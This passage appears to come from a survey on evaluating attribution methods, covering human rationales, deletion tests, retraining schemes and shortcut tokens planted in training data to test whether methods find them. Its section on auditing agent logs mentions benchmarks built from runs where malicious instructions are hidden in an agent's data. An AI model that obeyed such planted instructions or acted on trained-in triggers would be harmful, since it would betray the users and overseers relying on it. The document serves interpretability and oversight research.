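A method's DSA is 1 if it puts all its attribution on the labelled tokens and −1 if it puts it all on the story. But the results table gives HETA 5.10 on Llama and between 4.25 and 4.80 on the other three models, and five of the ten methods score above 1 on every model. Negative attribution scores could explain values above 1, because a large positive share in one passage could offset a negative share in the other. HETA's scores, however, cannot be negative by definition, so its figures do not fit the stated formula. The ranking of the methods still holds if every result was multiplied by the same number, but it may not hold if the normalisation differs between methods.

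Even if the scores were calculated correctly, a program could easily score well without any information about how the model reached its answer. It could take the model's answer, find the same word in the science passage and highlight only that. Whenever both annotators had marked the word, the program would get the maximum score of 1. Pramanik and colleagues also report perturbation tests, which do involve the model.

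### Tracing an agent's actions through the record

Labels written by a model are easier to justify when the question is about the text itself. AI agents use software tools over many steps and leave long logs. An auditor reading one may want to know which rule an action followed or where a number came from. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) introduces A3Bench, a benchmark of 1,396 such questions about logs from simulated customer service and from tests in which someone has hidden malicious instructions in an agent's data.

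The benchmark scores steps in the log instead of tokens. Each question has one correct source, plus any later steps that carried the information forward. Different questions about the same action can have different sources. For example, when an agent cancels a flight, the cancellation policy may come from the agent's instructions and the reservation number from the customer's message.

GPT-5.6 proposed the labels and people reviewed them. Two experienced reviewers then checked the sources and agreed on 97.2% of the 109 questions that both examined. Across the whole benchmark, at least one reviewer flagged 246 sources, or 17.6%. Liu and colleagues report that none of these was a clear error. In each case another step was also a plausible source, and the reviewers settled on one after discussion. The 17.6% is probably more informative than the 97.2%, because the reviewers were judging a source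 that had already been proposed, which is easier than finding one unaided. Excluding the flagged questions did not change which method came first overall.

In their own attribution method, three small open models read the log and rank its steps, partly by how strongly each step affects their preference for the agent's action over an alternative. If their top-ranked steps differ, a fourth model chooses among them. The method never queries the model that took the action. On 1,041 questions about an agent based on GPT-4.1, it found the labelled source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the models given only the log and the question, found it 60.4% of the time.

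The small overall lead hides large differences between types of question:

| What the question asks for | Small-model system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The policy behind an action | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| The origin of a value the agent used | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| The earlier failure that led to an action | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| The origin of an unsafe action | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The overall ranking depends on the benchmark's nearly equal mix of the four types. An auditor who mainly needs to trace account numbers or addresses should prefer Claude.

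Liu and colleagues state that their traces describe the visible history of an action and are distinct from causal attribution over the acting model's internal computation. In one of their examples, a customer service agent looked up a ZIP code at step 12, reused it in an order at step 17, and later entered it in an address update. The label is step 12, where the code first appeared, so their method was marked wrong for choosing step 17. Step 12 is the right answer for an auditor who wants to know where the code came from. But the agent may have copied the code from step 17 when it made the update, in which case step 17 is the right answer for an auditor who wants to know what the model used. In 73.3% of its errors on this type of question, the method chose a later mention of the right information.

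A smaller experiment also suggests that the labels measure something other than the acting model's computation. For 255 questions, the agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, so Liu and colleagues could use the same model for the attribution. Two smaller Granite models ranked the labelled sources higher than Qwen did, even though they were much less likely to choose the agent's action. If the labels recorded what Qwen had used, Qwen's own gradients should have had an advantage. Gradients are noisy, though, so this evidence is only suggestive.

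A3Bench can show whether a method finds where a value entered the log, which written rule applied to an action, or where a malicious instruction appeared before the agent did something unsafe. It can't show that the agent acted because of any of these. In one log, an agent asks a customer to confirm a new address, as its instructions require, but it might have asked without that rule, out of a habit acquired in training. To find out, an auditor would have to delete the rule and run the agent again.

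*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) studies longer chains of this kind. Its benchmark covers 3,970 passages from 685 conversations, and the ground truth for each passage is a graph of the earlier messages it depends on. Four GPT models drew the graphs. The researchers reviewed the graphs for 100 passages, and people decided the 1.1% of cases in which the models disagreed most. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that no person drew a graph from scratch, and that the scores measure agreement with an annotation standard, not with "the model's internal causal graph".

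In the main Tokengeist example, an airline agent tells a customer that her travel insurance will provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution, applied once to this claim, gives its highest score to the preceding message, which only confirms the cancellation. Tokengeist applies attribution again to each earlier message it finds, tracing the claim back to the customer's health reason and the ID she supplied. Across four models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

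Tang and colleagues call the failure of the single pass "provenance collapse". They explain that the model has already absorbed the early information into an intermediate message, so it never attends directly to the original source when it writes the final claim. If so, a low score for the original source accurately describes that final step. The high score for the cancellation message is harder to defend, since that message contains nothing about insurance. Either way, the full history is more useful to an overseer checking whether the customer qualifies for a refund.

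They also tried a method that compares the meanings of messages without using information from inside any model. With repeated tracing, it found 80.7% of the original sources on one of the two datasets, up from 58.5%. It was much worse at reconstructing the exact links between messages, with an F1 of 37.4. A method that averages the model's attention weights scored between 65.7 and 73.0, depending on the model. Attention can clearly help with the links, but most of the labelled sources can apparently be found from the text alone.

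### Finding the labelled step without tracing anything

Better labels do not remove this problem. Some benchmarks test whether a judge, usually a language model, can identify the step or agent that caused a failure. Researchers often create these failures by inserting an error, so they know where it is without asking a person or a model. Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that simple programs can still locate many of these errors without following what happened in the run.

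One of their cases is ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. In one run, it declares that a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step showed that the book was not there. Recognising this error should require comparing the two steps, but a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately picked the faulty step in all 311 runs. GPT-4.1, which read the full runs, found it in 58.8%. The way the researchers inserted the errors also made the agent's written reasoning stop after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

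Training on the labels made judges depend on this trace. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two open models on the ALFAgent labels, and both reached at least 99.7% accuracy. When Xu and Gao then added relevant reasoning to the steps after the error, without moving the error, the fine-tuned judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, fell by at most 9 points.

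On the AFTraj benchmark, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each located 82 of 163 failures, but only 36 were the same. The classifier did better on inserted errors (65.7% against 48.1%), while GPT-4.1 did much better on errors that agents had made on their own (54.5% against 20.0%). They tied because of the benchmark's mix of errors, just as Liu and colleagues' overall result depends on their mix of questions. The classifier would serve an overseer badly, because overseers mostly have to deal with errors that agents make on their own.

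Xu and Gao recommend that benchmark builders report how well a predictor does when given only a restricted part of the input. The same precaution would suit labels written by models. For A3Bench's questions about the origin of a value, a natural comparison is a plain text search for the value's first appearance in the log. For the photosynthesis example, the comparison is the program that highlights "leaves" wherever the word occurs in the science passage. If an attribution method scores no higher than such a search, its score is not evidence that it has found anything about the model.

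## Removing tokens and measuring what changes

A deletion test removes tokens from a text and measures how much the model's output changes. The result depends on how the model under examination responds, unlike human highlights or labels written by a second model, and the test needs no annotators. DeYoung and colleagues included two such measures in ERASER to assess faithfulness. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) call them by far the most widely used.

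Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its original label when it reads the whole text *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted tokens:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without it. It has low sufficiency, because the highlighted tokens alone almost restore the original probability. (The second name is confusing, since a lower number means that the tokens are more sufficient.) For the review "Great cast, dull plot, 3/10", to which the model gives a 0.95 probability of being negative, the two possible highlights score as follows:

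| Highlight | Token F1 with the person's mark | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3/10" | 0 | 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 | 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 |
| "dull" | 1 | 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 | 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 |

The rating does better on both deletion measures, which reverses the ranking by human agreement. A similar reversal occurred on ERASER's film reviews. Of the three attribution methods that DeYoung and colleagues compared, attention agreed best with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness (0.129), while LIME agreed worst and had the highest (0.187).

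Comprehensiveness scores can fall below zero. Removing "Great" from the example would probably make the model more confident that the review is negative, so a method that highlighted it would score below zero.

Most methods score every token, so the evaluator also has to decide how many to remove. DeYoung and colleagues first suggested removing the average number that people highlighted in the dataset, but the result then still depends partly on human judgement. In their published comparison, they instead averaged the results of removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

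Zhou and Shah combine the two measures by subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness. The original probability cancels out, leaving *m*(*r* alone) − *m*(*x* without *r*), which is 0.39 for "3/10" and −0.33 for "dull". The combined score therefore depends entirely on how the model handles reviews with pieces missing.

### When either of two cues is enough

Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." Any one of the adjectives is enough for a classifier to call this review positive, so removing just one changes almost nothing, and all three look unimportant when words are deleted one at a time.

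Suppose the example review also had "3/10" in its title. Removing either copy would leave the other, so each copy's comprehensiveness would be about zero instead of 0.40. Removing both would reveal their importance, but the benchmark would do that only if the attribution method had ranked both near the top. Sufficiency would still detect that each copy matters, because either one alone gives a probability of about 0.94. But it can't show that a highlight is incomplete. A developer who relied on it might strip the ratings from the ends of reviews and leave the ones in the titles.

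Long texts often contain this kind of duplication. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) highlighted the top 10% of tokens in ERASER's film reviews. Their classifier's average confidence was 85.8% when it received only the highlighted tokens and 77.7% when it received only the rest.

The original example contains a milder case, because "dull" adds little when the review also includes a rating. In a review without a rating, the same model might depend heavily on the word. Comprehensiveness measures what a token adds to the rest of the text, so an overseer who wants to know how the model treats unrated reviews would have to test it on some.

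### Text that nobody would write

Deleting tokens leaves texts such as "Great cast, plot, 3/10", or the single word "dull", which are unlike most of what the model saw in training. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. The model's output may change because the text is strange, whether or not the deleted tokens mattered.

This effect can be large in image classifiers. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of each photograph in ImageNet, a large image collection, with the average colour. A classifier trained on intact photographs correctly classified 76.7% of intact photographs but only 0.5% of damaged ones. A new classifier trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was still there, and the first classifier failed mainly because it had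 never seen such images.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that for a single trained model, the cause of a drop is clear, because replacing the tokens changed the output. Their own objection is that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model never learned from that data how to respond to inputs with missing tokens.

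In one hypothetical example, a sentiment classifier is trained on single words. If the evaluator replaces the word with a mask, a placeholder token, every score depends on the classifier's output when the mask is its only input. The training data contained no masks, so this output depends largely on the random numbers that training started from and on the developer's settings. Two classifiers that learned the same things about words could therefore get different scores.

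The rule for what takes the place of removed tokens is the replacement operator. Hase and colleagues compared five:

- cutting the tokens out and closing the gap
- putting a mask in their place
- setting the numbers that represent them to zero
- blocking the model's attention to them
- averaging the model's outputs over substitutes proposed by a language model

Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on SST-2 and on SNLI, the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI. Then they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Accuracy held up best when they masked the tokens or blocked attention to them. For BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.5 percentage points lower with zeroing than with masking. Replacing tokens with proposed substitute words regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a sign of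 how familiar the damaged text is to the model. That seems doubtful for the substitutes, because a natural replacement word can suggest the wrong label.

Their remedy is to include randomly damaged copies of the texts in the training data, with the original labels. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged text and, on average, 0.7 points less accurate on intact text. It almost erased the differences between operators, and it also changed the scores of the attribution methods. LIME's comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 0.52 to 0.36, while that of integrated gradients on SNLI rose from 0.34 to 0.43. Some of this change may be real, since a model trained differently may use the text differently. An overseer therefore can't apply the remedy to a finished model without changing the model she wants to check.

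Hsia and colleagues found that a classifier can score well on deletion tests without any improvement in its highlights. They added a component that recognised damaged texts and adjusted the classifier's confidence only on those. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention highlights rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlights for ordinary reviews stayed the same. Even random highlights reached 0.65 with this addition, while LIME had scored 0.38 without it. Developers may never do this deliberately, but the scores of any model that responds to damaged text in its own way will reflect both that response and the importance of the tokens.

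### ICE and the comparison with chance

One way to account for the damage is to compare the attribution method with removing the same number of tokens at random. DeYoung and colleagues included random scores as a baseline, and on FEVER attention barely beat it, with a comprehensiveness of 0.037 against 0.034. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) turns this comparison into a statistical test and repeats it with different operators.

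ICE stands for Intervention-Consistent Explanation. It keeps the 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest, removes or replaces the others, and calculates how much of the original prediction survives:

retention = (*s*(*r*) − *s*(∅)) / (*s*(*x*) − *s*(∅))

Here *s*(*x*) is the model's score for the full text, *s*(*r*) is its score when only the highlighted tokens remain, and *s*(∅) is its score for an empty text. ICE then repeats the calculation with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of these random sets that the highlighted set beats.

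The example review has five tokens, so ICE would keep one. If an empty review gets 0.50, "3/10" retains (0.94 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 98% of the prediction and "dull" retains 22%. If "Great", "cast" and "plot" each give less than 0.60 on their own, "dull" beats three of the five possible random choices, for an expected win rate of 60%, and "3/10" beats four, for 80%. Both rates are above 50%, so a method can beat chance by picking "dull", even though the model mostly uses "3/10".

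Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on seven open language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The texts came from SST-2, IMDb, e-SNLI and AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. They used two operators: deletion, which cuts out the other tokens, and retrieval infill, which replaces them with passages from other examples in the dataset after filtering out words that indicate a label.

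The largest gap between operators occurred for Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, on e-SNLI:

| Method | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infill |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

Attention is slightly better than gradients with deletion, but with infill it falls by 44 points to below chance, while gradients hardly change. An evaluator who used only one operator would therefore recommend attention or gradients depending on which operator they chose.

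This case is an outlier. Across the 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset, the median gap for attention was 1.7 points, and deletion gave the higher win rate in 67% of the combinations. On the longer IMDb reviews, infill gave the higher rate for four of the seven models. Llama 3.2's rate rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with infill. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it too much, while infill at least preserves its length. They recommend reporting results for both operators and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty.

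Basu and Chakraborty also argue that comparison with random sets cancels out the effects of unnatural text, because removing the highlighted tokens damages the text as much as removing random ones. Their own results with masks don't fit this well. On 100 SST-2 sentences, the win rate of attention for GPT-2, an older language model, was 59.8% with deletion but only 12.9% with one type of mask. If the damage cancelled out, switching to masks should not push a method so far below chance. They say that masks make models like GPT-2 produce degenerate outputs. Ties may also lower the win rate, which counts them as losses.

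With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of these involved gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call such attributions "anti-faithful", but 16 of the 18 had rates between 40% and 50%, and a chart in their paper uses that label only for rates below 40%. Most of these attributions were probably close to useless rather than misleading. The ranking of methods can also depend on how many tokens ICE keeps. For GPT-2 on German text, gradients beat attention when it kept 10% of the tokens (54.5% against 47.2%) but lost when it kept 50% (42.0% against 66.6%).

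Some individual failures are much clearer. In a test of Llama 3.1, gradients gave the top score to the word "a" in a description of a film as "gorgeous, witty, seductive". The highlighted tokens did worse than every random set with both operators. This strongly suggests that the method was wrong, rather than that the model behaved oddly.

### Filling the gap with realistic content

When gaps are filled with text from other reviews, each piece is fluent but the pieces don't fit together. In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose filling gaps with content that suits its surroundings. They work with images and use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to reconstruct the missing region. Their evaluations differ significantly from those of earlier tests, and they consider their own more reliable.

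Language models allow something similar for text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) replaces a prompt token instead of deleting it. The method averages the probability of the model's response over every token that could have stood in that place, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. The token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's original probability and this average.

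Realistic replacements avoid the strangeness, but they depend on the text that remains, and this affects the measured drop. Suppose an evaluator replaces "3/10" in the example with other ratings. The classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 if the new rating is low and 0.20 if it is high. If half the replacements are low, the average is about 0.58, a drop of 0.37. But a language model given "dull plot" may produce low ratings much more often. If four in five replacements are low, the average is 0.80 and the drop is only 0.15. The classifier relies on the rating just as much in both cases, but the second drop is smaller because the rating was easier to guess from the remaining text.

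Shortcuts often occur alongside proper evidence, which is why models can learn them. A generator that restores a shortcut from that evidence will therefore make the shortcut look less important. An overseer would learn more by choosing a high rating than by sampling likely ratings.

### Removing tokens by degrees

Cutting a ranking off at the top 20% ignores the scores themselves, so two methods with the same ranking get the same result even if one is far more certain than the other. In 2023, Zhao and Aletras proposed "soft" versions of the deletion measures that take the scores into account. The soft sufficiency test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and otherwise blanks out its representation. A higher result is better and means the model's output stayed closer to the original.

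*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out that methods with higher average scores keep more of the text. In the example review, a method that gives "3/10" a score of 0.9 and each of the other four tokens 0.1 keeps 1.3 tokens on average, while a method that gives every token 0.9 keeps 4.5. The second method hasn't identified which tokens matter, but the model will usually see almost the whole review and give almost the same output.

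Huang and Chan found this problem in practice. They ran the original soft sufficiency test on IMDb reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second out of eight, ahead of every established method. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the text. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

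With the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both main models Huang and Chan tested, Llama and Mistral. The corrected comprehensiveness test was less successful. On SST-2, random scores ranked first of nine methods for Mistral and second for Llama. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the text, which Huang and Chan can't fully explain. The model may need a lot of context to do the task, or the methods may put the top few tokens in the wrong order.

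Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness after the correction. Huang and Chan acknowledge that they designed Grad-ELLM to produce well-calibrated scores across the whole text, which suits soft tests better than tests that depend on the order of a few top tokens.

### Training a new model on what is left

Hooker and colleagues took the problem of unnatural inputs more seriously than most and retrained the model after every removal. Their procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

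1. Use the attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The better the method, the lower the accuracy should be.

They first tried it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the useless features were gone.

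On three real image collections, ordinary gradients, integrated gradients and a third common method did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. All three had seemed to work when the model was not retrained. Two methods that combine the squares or the variance of gradients from many noisy copies of an image did far better than random.

A deletion test without retraining measures what the original model used. Retraining changes this, however, so ROAR instead measures how much useful information the data still contain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate is no longer the one the attributions describe. In the film example, suppose a method correctly reports that the classifier relies on ratings. The evaluator deletes the ratings from all the reviews and trains a new classifier, which learns to use words such as "dull" and is almost as accurate. ROAR would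 give the method a poor score even though it was right about the original classifier.

Hooker and colleagues suggest that a sharp fall in accuracy at a later stage of removal would reveal such redundancy. That helps if the method eventually highlights every substitute for the rating. But the original classifier may never have used the substitutes, and a faithful method would then not highlight them.

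In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues attribute ROAR's low ratings of attribution methods to this leftover information. They identify one source of it that doesn't depend on redundancy. Many methods give negative scores to features that count against the predicted label. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so strongly negative features remain, and these can be very informative.

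This can happen with film reviews. In a negative review, the method gives "dull" a high score and "Great" a negative one, so ROAR deletes "dull" and keeps "Great". In a positive review, ROAR deletes "Great" and keeps "dull". A new classifier can then learn that "Great" means negative and "dull" means positive. Its high accuracy will make it seem that the method missed the important words, even though the method scored both correctly.

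The removals can carry information about the label, much like the codes that Jacovi and Goldberg looked for in selected tokens. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth list this leakage as a weakness of ROAR. They train the model on images with one patch removed regardless of content, so that a missing patch is familiar to the model and gives no clue to the label. They then delete each patch in turn and check whether patches with higher attribution scores cause larger drops in the output. This resembles the training that Hase and colleagues recommend, and it also requires a specially trained model.

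Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-scoring features instead of removing them. The new classifier then has only the features the method selected, so a good method should lead to high accuracy. They also replace full retraining with fine-tuning, which briefly adjusts the original model. The version that needs the least compute adjusts only the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a label. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining with features kept, and it leaves most of the original model intact.

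In their experiments on three small image datasets, ROAR again ranked all the methods below random. When they kept features instead of removing them, integrated gradients consistently came first. They regard this as a success because they had theoretical reasons to expect it, including that integrated gradients compares the input with an explicit blank. But their test uses the same kind of blank to represent missing pixels, which may favour the method. This didn't guarantee a good result, though, since integrated gradients did hardly better than random on SwinT, a larger model.

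Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping features, but the methods' results were too similar to distinguish the methods well. The newer tests give conflicting results on smoothing, which averages attributions over noisy copies of an image. Cai and colleagues found that it greatly improved integrated gradients on ImageNet, but Hesse and colleagues found that it harmed every method they tried it on. All of this work concerns images. Its findings about leftover information should apply to text, but its rankings of methods may not.

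### When the method and the test share an operation

One deletion test removes each token in turn and checks whether the changes in the output follow the order of the tokens' attribution scores. Zhou and Shah point out that occlusion must get a perfect result, because its scores are those same changes. For the same reason, no method can do better than occlusion on a test that removes only the top token and checks whether the label flips.

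Occlusion's advantage on these tests does not show that it is the best attribution method, because it loses that advantage when the test removes several tokens together. In Zhou and Shah's experiment on SST-2, it ranked fourth of the five standard methods, with a comprehensiveness of 0.51, well behind LIME at 0.68.

Zhou and Shah then asked why anyone should use a standard method when a program can search directly for the ranking with the best score. Their program builds the ranking one token at a time, keeping the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. It reached a comprehensiveness of 0.74 and also had the best sufficiency. It did well on average on several other measures too, even though optimising one measure could have led it to exploit that measure's quirks and do badly on others. They conclude that a definition of importance and a test of importance are two forms of the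 same thing. Any test defines a method, namely the one that would score best on it, and someone can write a test on which any given method scores best.

This makes comparisons between different kinds of methods hard to interpret. LIME relies on masking, and in DeYoung and colleagues' comparison it had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. It may well be the best of the three methods at predicting what happens when tokens are removed, but gradients or a different operator might better predict what happens when someone changes a word.

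The evaluator therefore defines importance by choosing an operator. In the film example, "3/10" matters by 0.40 when she deletes it, by 0.15 when she substitutes likely ratings, and perhaps not at all when she retrains the classifier without ratings. All three numbers can be correct because they measure different things. The first measures this classifier's response to an unrated review, the second depends on how easily the rating can be predicted from the rest of the review, and the third measures how much a classifier trained on this dataset depends on having ratings. An overseer checking a finished model should usually prefer deletion, or a substitution she has chosen herself, and should try a second operator before trusting a small difference between methods.

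None of these operators requires deciding in advance which tokens should matter. An overseer who has never thought about ratings can run the model six times, once on the full review and once with each of its five tokens deleted, and find that deleting "3/10" changes the output most. If the rating also appeared in the title, deleting one token at a time would miss it, but running the model on each token alone would still reveal it.

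## Features planted so that their importance is known

A deletion test can rank two attribution methods, but it can't show whether either is right, because nobody knows what the model used. Researchers can instead plant a feature in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether attribution methods find it. For instance, a developer could add an invented word to some film reviews and label all of those reviews negative. If the trained model then classifies every review containing that word as negative, regardless of the rest of the text, a faithful highlight has to include the word.

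*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes planting features as a way to get a controlled ground truth for what a model relies on, which human rationales can't provide. Confirming that the model relies on a planted feature is the difficult part, since it may ignore the feature or use only part of it.

### Three shortcuts made of invented tokens

Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in SST-2, IMDb and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1", which did not occur in the original texts, and tested three types of shortcut:

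- **Single token:** "#0" anywhere in the text means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

Each synthetic example was a randomly chosen text with the shortcut's tokens inserted at random positions and whatever label the shortcut required. A positive review could therefore be labelled negative. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, some ordinary texts also had one of the tokens inserted but kept their original labels, so that the model would see each token both with and without its special meaning.

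They then trained one model on the mixed data and a control model on the original data only. On new texts that all contained the shortcut, the models trained on mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time, so they had learned the shortcut. The control models were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label. On ordinary texts, training with the shortcuts lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three types.

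Bastings and colleagues use two measures. If a shortcut consists of *k* tokens, precision at *k* is the share of the *k* highest-scoring tokens that belong to it, averaged over all texts:

precision at *k* = (planted tokens among the top *k*) / *k*

Mean rank is the average number of top-ranked tokens needed to include every planted token. Suppose the example review becomes "Great #1 cast, dull #0 plot, 3/10", with the label positive because "#1" comes first. If a method ranks "#1" first, "dull" second, "3/10" third and "#0" fourth, its precision at 2 is 0.5 and its rank is 4.

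### Results for BERT and the LSTM

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. The table gives the precision of some of their methods on IMDb reviews, where random scores had a precision of about 0.01.

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
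|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

For BERT, the size of the gradient was clearly the best choice. Its precision was at least 0.99 on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, and the table shows the two lower figures. It did much worse on the LSTM, where it typically found only one token of a two-token shortcut. Gradient times input did better on the LSTM than on BERT. A developer who had tested these methods on only one model, or only with single-token shortcuts, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other cases.

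The first two rows use the same gradients but reduce them to scores differently. A token's gradient is a long list of numbers, and an analyst has to turn it into one score. Using the list's overall magnitude, calculated by either of two common formulas, works well for BERT. Using the mean lets positive and negative numbers cancel out, and the precision falls below 0.5. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used the mean, found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12–13% of the time.

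Other settings matter too. The precision of integrated gradients depended on the blank input. For BERT and the single token on IMDb, it was 0.99 with a blank made of mask tokens, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding tokens, but on SST-2 the padding blank was the best of the three. LIME did better with more partly masked copies of each text, finding the single token in 67% of the Wikipedia comments with 100 copies and 98% with 1,000. It also usually did better when it replaced words with BERT's token for unknown words than with its mask token, perhaps because only the unknown-word token appeared in BERT's training data for the task.

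Mean rank can expose failures that precision misses. For the token in context on IMDb, LIME had a respectable precision of 0.77 but a mean rank of 97, so an overseer would have had to go through 97 tokens, on average, to find both parts of the shortcut. If she had ranked tokens by the size of the gradient, she would have needed to go through about two.

These results give some support to the gradient map that ranked "eastwood" highest, since that model was also BERT. But "eastwood" is an ordinary word in an ordinary sentence, and the size of the gradient can't show which label the name favours because it has no sign. Bastings and colleagues also trained each model only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

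### When a planted feature is a valid ground truth

Suppose a developer adds "1/10" to every negative review and "9/10" to every positive one. The rating now predicts the label perfectly, but words such as "dull" still predict it fairly well. A model that gets 95% of the reviews right could be using either the rating or these words, so an attribution method that highlights "dull" might be correct.

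Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this by changing the labels first. In the film example, the developer would assign every review a label at random and then add a rating to match. The original words would no longer predict anything, so any model with high accuracy would have to use the rating. More generally, they keep each original label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. For a task with two labels, this limits the expected accuracy of any model that ignores the planted feature:

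highest expected accuracy without the planted feature = max(*r*, 1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the limit is 50%. If *r* is 0.8, the limit is 80%, and a model that scores 95% on a large test set must be using the planted feature for some of its predictions.

Zhou and colleagues rejected an earlier ground truth because it lacked this step. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues had placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that always matched the animal. Because their model could identify the class from the background alone, they concluded that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate with the background alone, the animal alone, or both. The model could have used either, so a method that highlighted the dog was not necessarily wrong. Cutting out the dog doesn't show which one the model used, because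 the dog-shaped hole in the background also reveals the class.

A model can also use the absence of a feature. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model could look only at the top edge and answer "negative" whenever it finds no watermark there. The correct highlight for a negative image would then be the empty top edge, not the watermark at the bottom. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the ground truth as the joint effective region, which includes every part of the image that the planting procedure could have changed under any label.

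Absence is harder to handle in text because there is no token to highlight. If only negative reviews included a rating, for example, the model could recognise positive reviews by the missing rating. Bastings and colleagues avoid this by giving each label its own token or order of tokens. Their synthetic examples also meet the condition about labels, since the control model's 50% accuracy shows that the rest of the text doesn't help predict the label.

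### Highlights that should have been easy

Zhou and colleagues used their procedure to train 100 image classifiers on pairs of similar bird species. They assigned the labels at random and altered the positive images in one of five ways: blurring the edges, darkening the centre, changing the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe or adding a watermark. About 70% of the classifiers reached an accuracy above 95%, and the researchers tested five attribution methods on those. Their measure is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the joint effective region:

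attribution share = (sum of absolute scores inside the region) / (sum of absolute scores everywhere)

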